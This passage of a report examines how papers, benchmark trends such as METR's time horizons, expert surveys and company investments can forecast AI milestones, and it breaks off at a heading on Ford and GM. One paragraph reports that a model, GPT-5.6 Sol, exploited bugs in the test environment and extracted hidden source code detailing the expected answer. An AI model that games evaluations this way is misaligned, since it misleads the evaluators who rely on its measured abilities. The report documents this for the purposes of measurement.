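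Progress has recently been fast, though. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026) describes a system in which a general-purpose AI model looks at camera images, writes code and commands a robot arm. The team, at Apple, tested the system on twelve tabletop tasks, such as nesting cups and pouring cubes onto a plate, and it succeeded in 104 of 108 trials. Two leading specialist policies, which are neural networks trained on robot data, succeeded in 49 and 30. The comparison somewhat favours Apple's system, because it could recover from errors in the arm's controller that ended a trial for the other two. It was also slow, taking 280 seconds on average for a successful trial, and the robot spent 211 of those seconds waiting for the model to reason. Bagherieh and colleagues say that such systems are not practical yet.

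Household work that uses the whole body is harder. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested how well nine models could control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model completed 61 of its 100 attempts. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models together placed only five dishes in the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

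Most of the missing parts came from general-purpose models that can recognise objects, follow instructions and plan. Companies developed these models mainly for uses outside robotics. A reader in 2019 might have counted the three abilities as separate problems and multiplied the probabilities of solving each. Zaremba saw the change coming by 2021, when he told the podcast that pretraining on large amounts of existing data now looked far cheaper than letting robots generate their own. Simulation is still used, but more narrowly. Figure trained the balance component of its Helix 02 system in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*.

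### When a paper reports a failure

A paper that reports a limitation of AI systems measures a failure and often implies that the failure will last. The measurement can be correct even if that prediction is wrong.

*PlanBench* (2022) introduced a set of planning problems for language models, taken from competitions for traditional planning programs. In one type, Blocksworld, the model has to find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Valmeekam, one of the benchmark's developers, wrote in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that progress on it had been surprisingly slow despite a flood of new models. He then tested OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. He called its performance "a quantum improvement", though it was still far from solving the whole benchmark.

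The measurements of the older models were accurate, but someone who had extrapolated from two years of slow progress would not have predicted o1's jump, because OpenAI had changed how it trained the model. Valmeekam discusses o1 as a "large reasoning model", a new kind of system, so the result doesn't necessarily refute the claim that large language models can't plan. This distinction is useful for understanding the models but doesn't help a forecaster, who wants to know whether any AI system can plan. A paper about a limitation supports a late date only if the reason for the limitation also applies to the systems companies will build next.

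By 2026, general-purpose models were planning in much messier settings. In selected demonstrations by Bagherieh and colleagues, a model used a robot arm to win a chess game and a balance scale to sort metal brackets by weight. These demonstrations don't show how often such plans fail, which was one of Valmeekam's concerns about o1.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by Apple researchers, concluded that reasoning models run into the same "fundamental limitations" as other models, but on larger puzzles. The researchers gave puzzles of adjustable size to pairs of models, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly. The direct model did about as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning model did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero.

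A rebuttal, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objected that some of the puzzles had no solution and that the test confused reasoning with the ability to write out very long answers. One of its authors gives the AI model Claude Opus credit for most of the writing, which is no reason to dismiss the argument. Simple arithmetic shows why length matters. In the puzzle of moving a tower of disks from one peg to another, n disks need at least 2^n − 1 moves. Suppose a model knows the method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time:

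| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0% |

The model's ability is the same in every row, but its accuracy collapses. The real models may have failed for a different reason, and even a small error rate is a weakness in long tasks. But we would see a collapse to zero with or without a fundamental limit on reasoning, so it is weak evidence for one. By April 2026, the best systems could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours with 80% success. That is hard to reconcile with a general inability to handle long problems, although those systems could run code and check their work.

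A reported failure can also depend on the software around the model. On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated robot tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.8% with control software from Bagherieh and colleagues at Apple. Another group had reported 25.3% for the same model with different software. That group used only 30 of the tasks, so part of the gap may come from the selection. But the Apple team's own result fell to 36.8% when they replaced the camera images with written descriptions. An older model, Opus 4.5, scored only 35.2% with the full software, so a reader can't tell from a score near 35% whether the model or the software is the problem.

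A system sometimes fails a test because the test is flawed. Bagherieh and colleagues examined 173 failed attempts by their best system and attributed 121 of them to the benchmark, either because the gripper couldn't hold the object or because the automatic checker rejected a correct result. They had an interest in blaming the benchmark, but their explanation resembles the complaint about the unsolvable puzzles.

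The same caution applies to *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), which reports that no tested robot policy succeeded more than 30% of the time on any of its tasks. The tasks require common sense about objects, and all the tested policies were specialist robot models. The result is plausible, since one of those models, π0.5, also did badly in the Apple team's trials. But it gives little reason to expect general-purpose models to fail at the same tasks, because no general-purpose model controlled the robot in that comparison.

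### How far to trust one result

A success can depend on its setup as much as a failure can. Before working on Rubik's Cube, OpenAI had trained the same type of hand to turn a block to requested positions, and the hand managed an average of 18.8 turns in a row. When Akkaya and colleagues later ran the same network on updated equipment, the average was 4.0. With ten trials each, luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, and they attribute it to changes in the hand and the simulation. If a laboratory can lose most of its own result by upgrading its equipment, other laboratories may well struggle to reproduce that result. One case can't show how common this is in machine learning, but it is a good reason to wait for a second group's result before moving a forecast date very far.

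Even when a result is solid, a forecast based on it depends on experiments that nobody has run yet. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested how well people predict experimental results. They took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, removed the results and asked which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers in language processing, assigned five to each topic, and took the majority vote on 45 pairs. The majority chose correctly for 22 pairs (48.9%), slightly below the 50% expected from chance.

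Wen and colleagues trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. It was right on 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%) and on 77% of a larger test set of 1,585 pairs. Without this training, leading models did no better than chance. Mathematically complex ideas that didn't work often misled the human experts but usually did not mislead the trained model.

Forty-five pairs are too few to prove that experts have no skill. A panel that was right 60% of the time would still get 22 or fewer correct about one time in twelve. Wen and colleagues also describe the pairs as a challenging subset, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each. Still, the experts were judging ideas in their own specialties, so a reader who knows less should not be very confident about which method will close a gap.

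Later work suggests that experience with actual experiments helps models predict which research ideas will succeed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that cheaper models trained on past comparisons predict at least as well as leading models. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which used more than 2,600 records of AI experiments, the correlation between a model's predicted ranking and the true one rose by 0.27 when the model could draw on earlier experiments of the same type. Access to those experiments could help more than switching to another model. If the same is true of people, a company with thousands of unpublished experiments can judge a new idea much better than an outsider who reads only the papers.

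None of these three studies measures how often promising papers led to a milestone, so that rate remains unknown. The robot hand and Go papers show only that some promising papers lead to a breakthrough and others don't.

### Yudkowsky's argument that there is no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, doubts in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that anyone can recognise the decisive results in time. He points to people who misjudged their own inventions. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky thinks that "fifty years" expresses the feeling of not knowing how to do something, much like the habitual waits in Alexander's fixed-distance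 hypothesis.

He adds that a breakthrough depends on the people who know the most, so everyone else is even less likely to see it coming. Researchers also tend to judge difficulty by the tools they have now. He estimated that a graduate student could do in a week most of what had been possible with neural networks five years earlier. Warning signs look obvious afterwards because we know which ones mattered. He argues that people at the time saw the same signs but had no way to tell which ones mattered.

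Yudkowsky chose Wright and Fermi as examples because they were wrong, so their cases can't show how common such mistakes are, and he accepts that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. A commenter on the essay gave the example of someone rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. That person should expect to need 20 more rolls at every stage, including just before the 1, so the last forecast is correct even though it looks foolish afterward. Good forecasters would look just as bad if a breakthrough could come at any time.

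Another commenter, Sarah, replied that a lack of visible progress is at least weak evidence that a breakthrough isn't near. New papers surprised her about as often by what AI still couldn't do as by what it could, which she wouldn't expect if secret research were far ahead. The history of Go also counts against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's argument, because Bernhardsson named the winning combination of methods within days of reading the decisive paper. He didn't say when a program using it would beat a professional.

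Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said AI would not score 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Scores at the time were between 50% and 60%, and within months a new paper reported scores of up to 70%. The other said a robot would not be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them.

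The dishwasher answer has held up well. Figure showed a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in January 2026, more than eight years after the essay. But The Decoder noted that the dishes were plastic and that the company didn't disclose how many attempts it took. When Artificial Analysis gave its simulated robot a breakable dish, seven models broke it at least once. So some experts can tell which problems are still far from a solution, at least over a two-year period.

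Yudkowsky's explanation for false alarms is that the first impressive tasks AI manages will tend to be those whose difficulty people had overestimated the most. For OpenAI's system, solving a Rubik's Cube with one hand was a separate skill from general dexterity, but it looks like proof of general dexterity because a person who can do it can also handle most other objects.

Choosing the warning signs beforehand is one way to avoid hindsight. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni calls such signs "canaries". One objection, raised in the forum discussion *New article from Oren Etzioni*, is that they help only if enough time remains between the warning and the event. The signs also have to measure the right thing. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for humanoid robots, including hanging up a dress shirt and opening a door with a key, and expected them to take years.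 According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. Holson was clearly wrong about the date, but a year after he published the challenges, Figure's robots still failed at 44% of their chores in unfamiliar homes.

### Papers that appear late or never

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes parts of the report. "Strategic" papers on generative AI have to wait six months before publication, and researchers often need to convince several colleagues that a paper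 should be published. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, if it had made the discovery now.

A six-month embargo is long compared with the warning readers have had from past papers. The Go papers came out ten months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, so a six-month embargo would have left readers with four months' warning.

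DeepMind also held back research that showed its own models performing worse or revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Papers on limitations can therefore go unpublished as well as papers on successes, so outsiders can't correct for the secrecy simply by moving all their predicted dates earlier. Competitors may know more than the public, since researchers and engineers who leave DeepMind for rival labs presumably take some of what they know with them. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reports that 25% of those who left in the previous year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

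The invented list of fifty open problems from the start of the report can show how secrecy changes the evidence. Suppose that companies had kept half of its 20 promising papers secret, chosen at random:

| | Solved within five years | Not solved within five years | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promising paper | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| No public promising paper | 6 | 34 | 15% |

The chance of a solution after a public paper is still 40%, but the chance without a public paper is now 15% instead of 7%, so its absence is much less reassuring. Companies don't choose at random which papers to hold back. If they mostly hold back the ones that bring a solution closer, a larger share of the public papers will be false alarms, and the 40% will fall.

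## Papers that extend a measured trend

A trend paper extrapolates from past progress to a date that anyone can check later, as Levy did for chess in 1986. The best-known recent example, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), projected that at some point between late 2028 and early 2031, AI systems would have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person a month. That window is still two years away, but we can already check the trend line against results at earlier dates.

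### Predicting a loss and predicting an ability

Researchers had extended trends in language models before, with great success, but mostly in a quantity that users never see. The loss of a language model is a number that measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power for training, roughly as

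loss ∝ (computing power)^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used a curve of this kind to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of short programming problems. But larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on a test of whether a model can judge a bet without being misled by its outcome, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

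Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the inputs that carry real predictive information. But we can't infer from a future model's loss whether it will be able to repair a large program. Benchmark scores are closer to what people care about, but Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The best models then get nearly everything right, which leaves no trend to extend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody had built a test easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025. METR addressed this by combining several tests and putting them on one scale, the time a skilled person needs.

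### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, which take a person anywhere from a few seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, to around 30 hours. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and the researchers used the times of the successful attempts to set each task's length. Thirteen leading models from 2019 to 2025 then tried the tasks, and software scored the results.

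For each model, the researchers fitted a curve that links the length of a task to the chance of success. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply the chance falls. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%. With b at 0.86, a model with a horizon of one hour completes 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. This matches the paper's finding that 80% horizons are roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. The ratio can be larger, though. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

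The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and draw a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals:

horizon after d days = starting horizon × 2^(d/D)

Kwa and colleagues found that AI models' time horizon doubled about every seven months. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes in February 2025. A working month is 167 hours, about 200 times as long, so reaching it takes 7.6 doublings. At seven months each, that puts a one-month horizon in August 2029, well inside the paper's published window.

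In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI progress, praises the care that went into the tasks but considers human time a flawed measure of difficulty. His objection has some force, because multiplying two long numbers takes a person minutes and a computer almost no time. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a short account of the same research, supports the measure with the finding that the time experts take strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a more abstract objection, that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may be a much smaller step than going from one-month to two-month tasks. That is a good reason not to say that AI is "improving exponentially"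 in general. It matters less for predicting when a model will complete month-long tasks, which requires the trend to continue but doesn't require each doubling to be an equal gain in capability.

### The forecast against later models

METR later revised the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 60 minutes. If the best horizon had then doubled every 207 days, it would have reached about 3.2 hours by 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for that model is about 12 hours, a level the trend would not have reached until March 2027.

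METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, and in March 2026 it made a correction that lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. Neither change explains the gap, because the 60 minutes and the 12 hours both come from the newer set of tasks, and taking another 20% off the 12 hours would still leave 9.6. The measurement is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Even 5 hours is more than the forecast 3.2, so the forecast was almost certainly too slow, but it is hard to say by how much.

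METR changed the tasks again in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. If this is the usual 50% horizon, the original trend line would have put that horizon in March 2028, about eighteen months after OpenAI released Astra. Sarma and colleagues' faster scenario, which had week-long projects arriving perhaps by late 2026, was much closer. Kwa and colleagues had noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but most readers remembered the seven-month doubling time.

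### What forecasters expected of the same measurement

In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The median was 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added while the survey was still open, had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

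The panel's answers are very close to what the old trend would have predicted. The best value when the survey opened was 1.5 hours on 20 April. If it doubled every 207 days, as in the old trend, it would reach 3.5 hours on 31 December. If it doubled every 89 days, the fastest rate METR had published in January, it would reach almost 11 hours. We don't know how many panellists did this calculation, but the typical forecast didn't allow for the acceleration that METR had already reported.

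They were even more cautious about the following years. The median expert gave an even chance that models would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only 1.2 doublings, so the experts' two medians imply that the doubling time would lengthen to between 2.5 and 3.25 years. Superforecasters said 2028, and the public said 2037.

The year isn't over, and the final value depends partly on which models METR measures. METR has limited capacity and skips some, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. But the experts' medians for 2026 are probably already too low. If Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be eight hours at the usual ratio of five, and still 3.7 hours at Opus 4.5's wider ratio. If the usual ratio holds, the eight-hour milestone that the median expert expected in 2030 arrived within months of the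 survey. This is only an estimate, and the new tasks may not be comparable with the ones the panel had in mind.

### Which part of the trend to extend

A trend's doubling time depends on the starting year chosen. In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three starting years. The table uses each one to extrapolate from the best horizon available then, 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025).

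| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon in early September 2026 | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 14.5 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 48 hours | February 2027 |

The same data give dates 17 months apart. The roughly 40 hours reported for Astra is closest to the last row, so the most recent stretch of the trend was the best guide this time, but it isn't always. In 2011, Yamashita extrapolated from the recent progress of Go programs, which slowed down soon afterward.

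The choice of tasks also affects the slope. For models since 2023, METR's old tasks give a doubling time of 165 days and the newer ones give 131 days. The newer tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so the line was steeper for the same models. METR thinks it drew the added tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty.

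To choose between the rows, a forecaster needs to know why progress sped up. One possible reason is that AI systems are now helping to build their successors, which METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR found the company's internal index of model capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If that is right and the effect keeps growing, even the 89-day line could be too slow. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

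Faster growth in spending and other inputs also appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If so, progress should slow when spending growth does. The trend may also encourage spending that helps it continue. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, in the Indian Express, describes AI companies competing for the highest time horizon and spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of continuing the curve. It compares METR's chart with Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a chip, which lasted more than fifty years. Moore's law is weak evidence that this trend will last, because people tend to forget trends that soon stopped.

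### When a test runs out of hard tasks

To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and by early 2026 it had few left. Its set of 228 tasks included 31 that take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. Only five tasks took 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR therefore gave the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours".

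This is why the range for Opus 4.6 was so wide. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artifact. The November results suggest the acceleration was real, though they depend on new tasks.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that Mythos had reached the limit of the test only at a 50% success rate, and that there was plenty of room left at 80%. He is right, so the 80% horizon is the better one to extrapolate when models get close to the limit of a test. If a model's 80% horizon is three hours, the test still has many longer tasks.

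Cheating causes a different kind of error. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model before it. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored such attempts, and that METR didn't consider either number reliable. The two numbers are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is more than a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

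When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used five selected tasks instead of the whole set. Those tasks may be more informative about a very capable model, but they don't provide another data point for the earlier trend. The November update added much longer tasks, which solves the problem until models can do those too.

### From benchmark tasks to real work

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would only describe performance on METR's tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the time horizon is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. He lists differences between the tasks and real work that Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Software can score every answer, no task involves other people or AI systems, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have any consequences. He also objects that METR timed a very small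 and biased sample of people.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. If that holds for real work, messiness delays the milestone without slowing the trend. If the measured horizon is ten times too long, the forecast is early by 3.3 doublings, or a little under two years at the seven-month pace.

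They also found that the choice of human comparison group matters a great deal. On some of METR's own programming problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor 16 hours might therefore take an employee who knows the program one to three hours.

Naam accepts that progress would soon make up for a fixed handicap, since a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings. But he thinks the handicap is growing, based on data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' use of AI. He puts the 80% horizon on this work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Between June and October, OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

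OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. They appear in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article from the Russian technology site iXBT. The last two rows come from fitting METR's curve to the two success rates in each column, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths:

| | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
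| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon on real research tasks doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Both sides could therefore be right, because OpenAI's agents have become much better at long tasks but still fail too many short ones, the unreliability Marcus complains about. The 80% figures are less reliable because they require extending the curve far beyond the two measured points, although the last one happens to agree with Naam's. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If they chose harder ones, the table understates the progress.

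An average over all research tasks can also hide large differences between them. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. A trend measured on a particular job, if there is one, is therefore better evidence of when AI will take over that job.

There may not yet be a measured trend for work that requires judgment. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and companies can therefore train models by trial and error. METR's November tests included tasks without a simple right answer. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue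 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR did rate newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for those of a year earlier. But two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

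## What companies' decisions reveal

Where nobody has measured a trend, companies' spending can still be useful evidence of when AI will reach a milestone. A company may have unpublished experimental results that survey respondents haven't seen. It also has more reason to be careful, because it can lose billions by building a factory on the belief that a milestone is five years away if it takes thirty, while a researcher who gives AI Impacts the same forecast loses nothing. But a decision to invest shows only that the company thought the bet was worth making, which can be true even if the bet will probably fail.

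### The belief behind an investment

A company can expect to gain from an investment when

probability of success × payoff > cost

The smallest probability of success that justifies an investment is the cost divided by the payoff. A company that spends $1 billion on a project that could earn $50 billion only needs to believe that the chance of success is above 2%, so the spending doesn't by itself show that the company expects to succeed.

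The rule doesn't give a date either. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so a distant payoff has to be more probable to justify the same cost. If the company wants a return of 10% a year, the numbers are:

| The $50 billion arrives | Value today | Smallest probability that justifies $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| at once | $50 billion | 2% |
| in 10 years | $19.3 billion | 5.2% |
| in 20 years | $7.4 billion | 13.5% |

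The same investment is consistent with a 6% chance of success in ten years and with a 14% chance in twenty.

Companies also rarely commit the whole sum at once. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and pays off $50 billion if it succeeds. If the company had to pay everything up front, it would need to believe the chance of success was at least 20%. But suppose it can pay $1 billion for a trial and spend the other $9 billion only if the trial goes well, in which case the chance of success is 50%. After a good trial, the project is worth 0.5 × 50 − 9 = $16 billion, so the trial is worth paying for if it has more than a 1 in 16 chance of going well. At that threshold, the overall chance of success is only about 3%. Spending on a trial is therefore much weaker evidence than the spending that follows a good one.

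If a company is willing to invest at low odds of success, its decision to invest can be uninformative even if it knows a great deal. Suppose the AI problems in a group have an average chance of 20% of being solved within five years, and the company can tell from its unpublished experiments that half of them have a 35% chance and the other half 5%. If it invests only when the chance is above 10%, it funds only the promising half, and an outsider who sees an investment can raise the estimate for that problem from 20% to 35%. If it invests whenever the chance is above 2%, it funds them all and the outsider learns nothing from the investment. So it helps to ask whether the company would have made the same decision if its experiments had gone badly.

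### Ranking decisions by what they imply

Some decisions make sense only if a company is fairly sure of itself, while others require almost no belief at all.

| Decision | What the company loses if it is wrong | What it has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing a target | some credibility, often years later | very little |
| Buying a research team | the price of the team | there is a small chance of a large payoff |
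| Building capacity | whatever it can't recover through other uses | demand will come from somewhere |
| Replacing a working product | income from the old product | the new one is good enough, or soon will be |
| Accepting liability | the cost of each failure | the system already fails rarely |
| Withdrawing | its share of a later success | its own chances don't justify the remaining cost |

A team can be useful to a company even if it never reaches the milestone. IBM could hope for publicity from its chess project, and Google had many possible uses for DeepMind besides Go. Building new computing capacity costs more than funding a team, but a data centre built for one AI product can run another. Replacing a working product is stronger evidence that a company expects AI to reach the milestone, because the company gives up income it already has.

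Of all company decisions, accepting liability gives outsiders the best evidence of how reliable a system is now. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* cites media reports that Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), agreed to pay between $8 million and $12 million to a pedestrian after an accident. Suppose a robotaxi company earns $2 per ride after all other costs. One $10 million settlement uses up the earnings from five million rides. At 500,000 rides a week, the company loses money if such accidents happen more than once every ten weeks, so it must expect them less often than that.

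The decisions that best show what a company believes tend to come too late to give much warning. A company may announce a target five years before the product is ready, but it can do so without much confidence of meeting it. Accepting liability for a system is stronger evidence, but by then the system already exists.

Withdrawing is at the bottom of the table because it concerns the company's own prospects, which can get worse while the technology improves.

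### What carmakers promised in 2016

Driverless cars are a good test of these ideas because several companies named dates, spent heavily and then either delivered or gave up. In August 2016, Ford promised to put a car with no steering wheel or pedals on the road within five years, at first for ride-hailing (Durbin, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, 2016). BMW had already promised a fully autonomous car for 2021 (MIT Technology Review, *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car*). Neither company met its deadline.

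Ford's initial spending was modest compared with its promise. It bought the Israeli machine-learning firm SAIPS, invested $75 million in the laser-sensor company Velodyne and planned to double its staff in Silicon Valley. In 2017 it backed Argo AI, a start-up that began with a $1 billion investment, according to CUNY (2022), a business-news site at the City University of New York. Ford later said it had expected to bring Level 4 technology to market by 2021, Smart Cities Dive reports. A Level 4 car drives without human help, but only in certain areas or conditions.

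By the calculation above, a company need only believe it has a 2% chance of success to justify spending $1 billion in pursuit of $50 billion. For a carmaker, the threshold could be even lower. If a rival's robotaxis might destroy $50 billion of the carmaker's existing business, and its own robotaxis would prevent that, success is worth $100 billion and the threshold falls to 1%. In 2021, Ford's managers may well have believed their project would succeed, but the investment would have made sense even if they thought it would probably fail.

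### What experts and the public expected

Two years before Ford's announcement, experts had given later dates than Ford's. In *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems*, Underwood reported a Delphi study that asked 20 specialists, mainly from the car industry, when different systems would reach the market. Their median was about 2025 for high automation, in which a car drives itself on highways and some ordinary streets. The median was 2030 for full automation, in which a car can make every trip a human driver could. The middle half of the answers for full automation ranged from 2025 to 2035, but one panellist said 2019 and another said never.

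The carmakers' announcements that Underwood had collected covered only traffic-jam assistance and highway driving by 2020. Ford's promise therefore went well beyond what the industry had been saying in public, and it came four years before the panel's date for high automation.

The panel's agreement may be less meaningful than it looks. Across all the systems, the number of "never" answers fell from nine in the first round to one in the third, which Underwood takes as a sign of growing confidence. But the panellists saw a summary of everyone's answers between rounds, so some doubters may have given in. Underwood also surveyed 217 people at one conference and 157 at another, but they received the panel's medians with the questions, so their answers aren't an independent check.

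Surveys of the general public asked about a later stage, when most cars in the respondent's country could drive themselves. *When will most cars drive fully automatically*, which covers surveys from 2014 to early 2019, reports a median of 2030. Respondents at a technical university said 2040. Between 2014 and 2016, 15% to 22% of the public expected most cars to be driverless by 2020, but by 2018 only 3% to 5% did. People who had heard of Google's driverless car or Tesla's Autopilot named earlier years. They may have known more about the technology, or the companies' publicity may have influenced them, in which case the surveys partly reflect the companies' claims.

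The panel's date for high automation was about right. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was carrying passengers on city streets before it began using California's freeways in November 2025. The panel may have had in mind a car that people could buy, which would make the forecast look too early. The panel was less accurate about freeway driving, which seemed easier. University of Michigan-Dearborn's *The road ahead* (2014) reports that more than half of the panellists expected fail-safe automated freeway driving to be on the market by 2020, about five years before Waymo's freeway rides began.

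### Why Ford and GM withdrew

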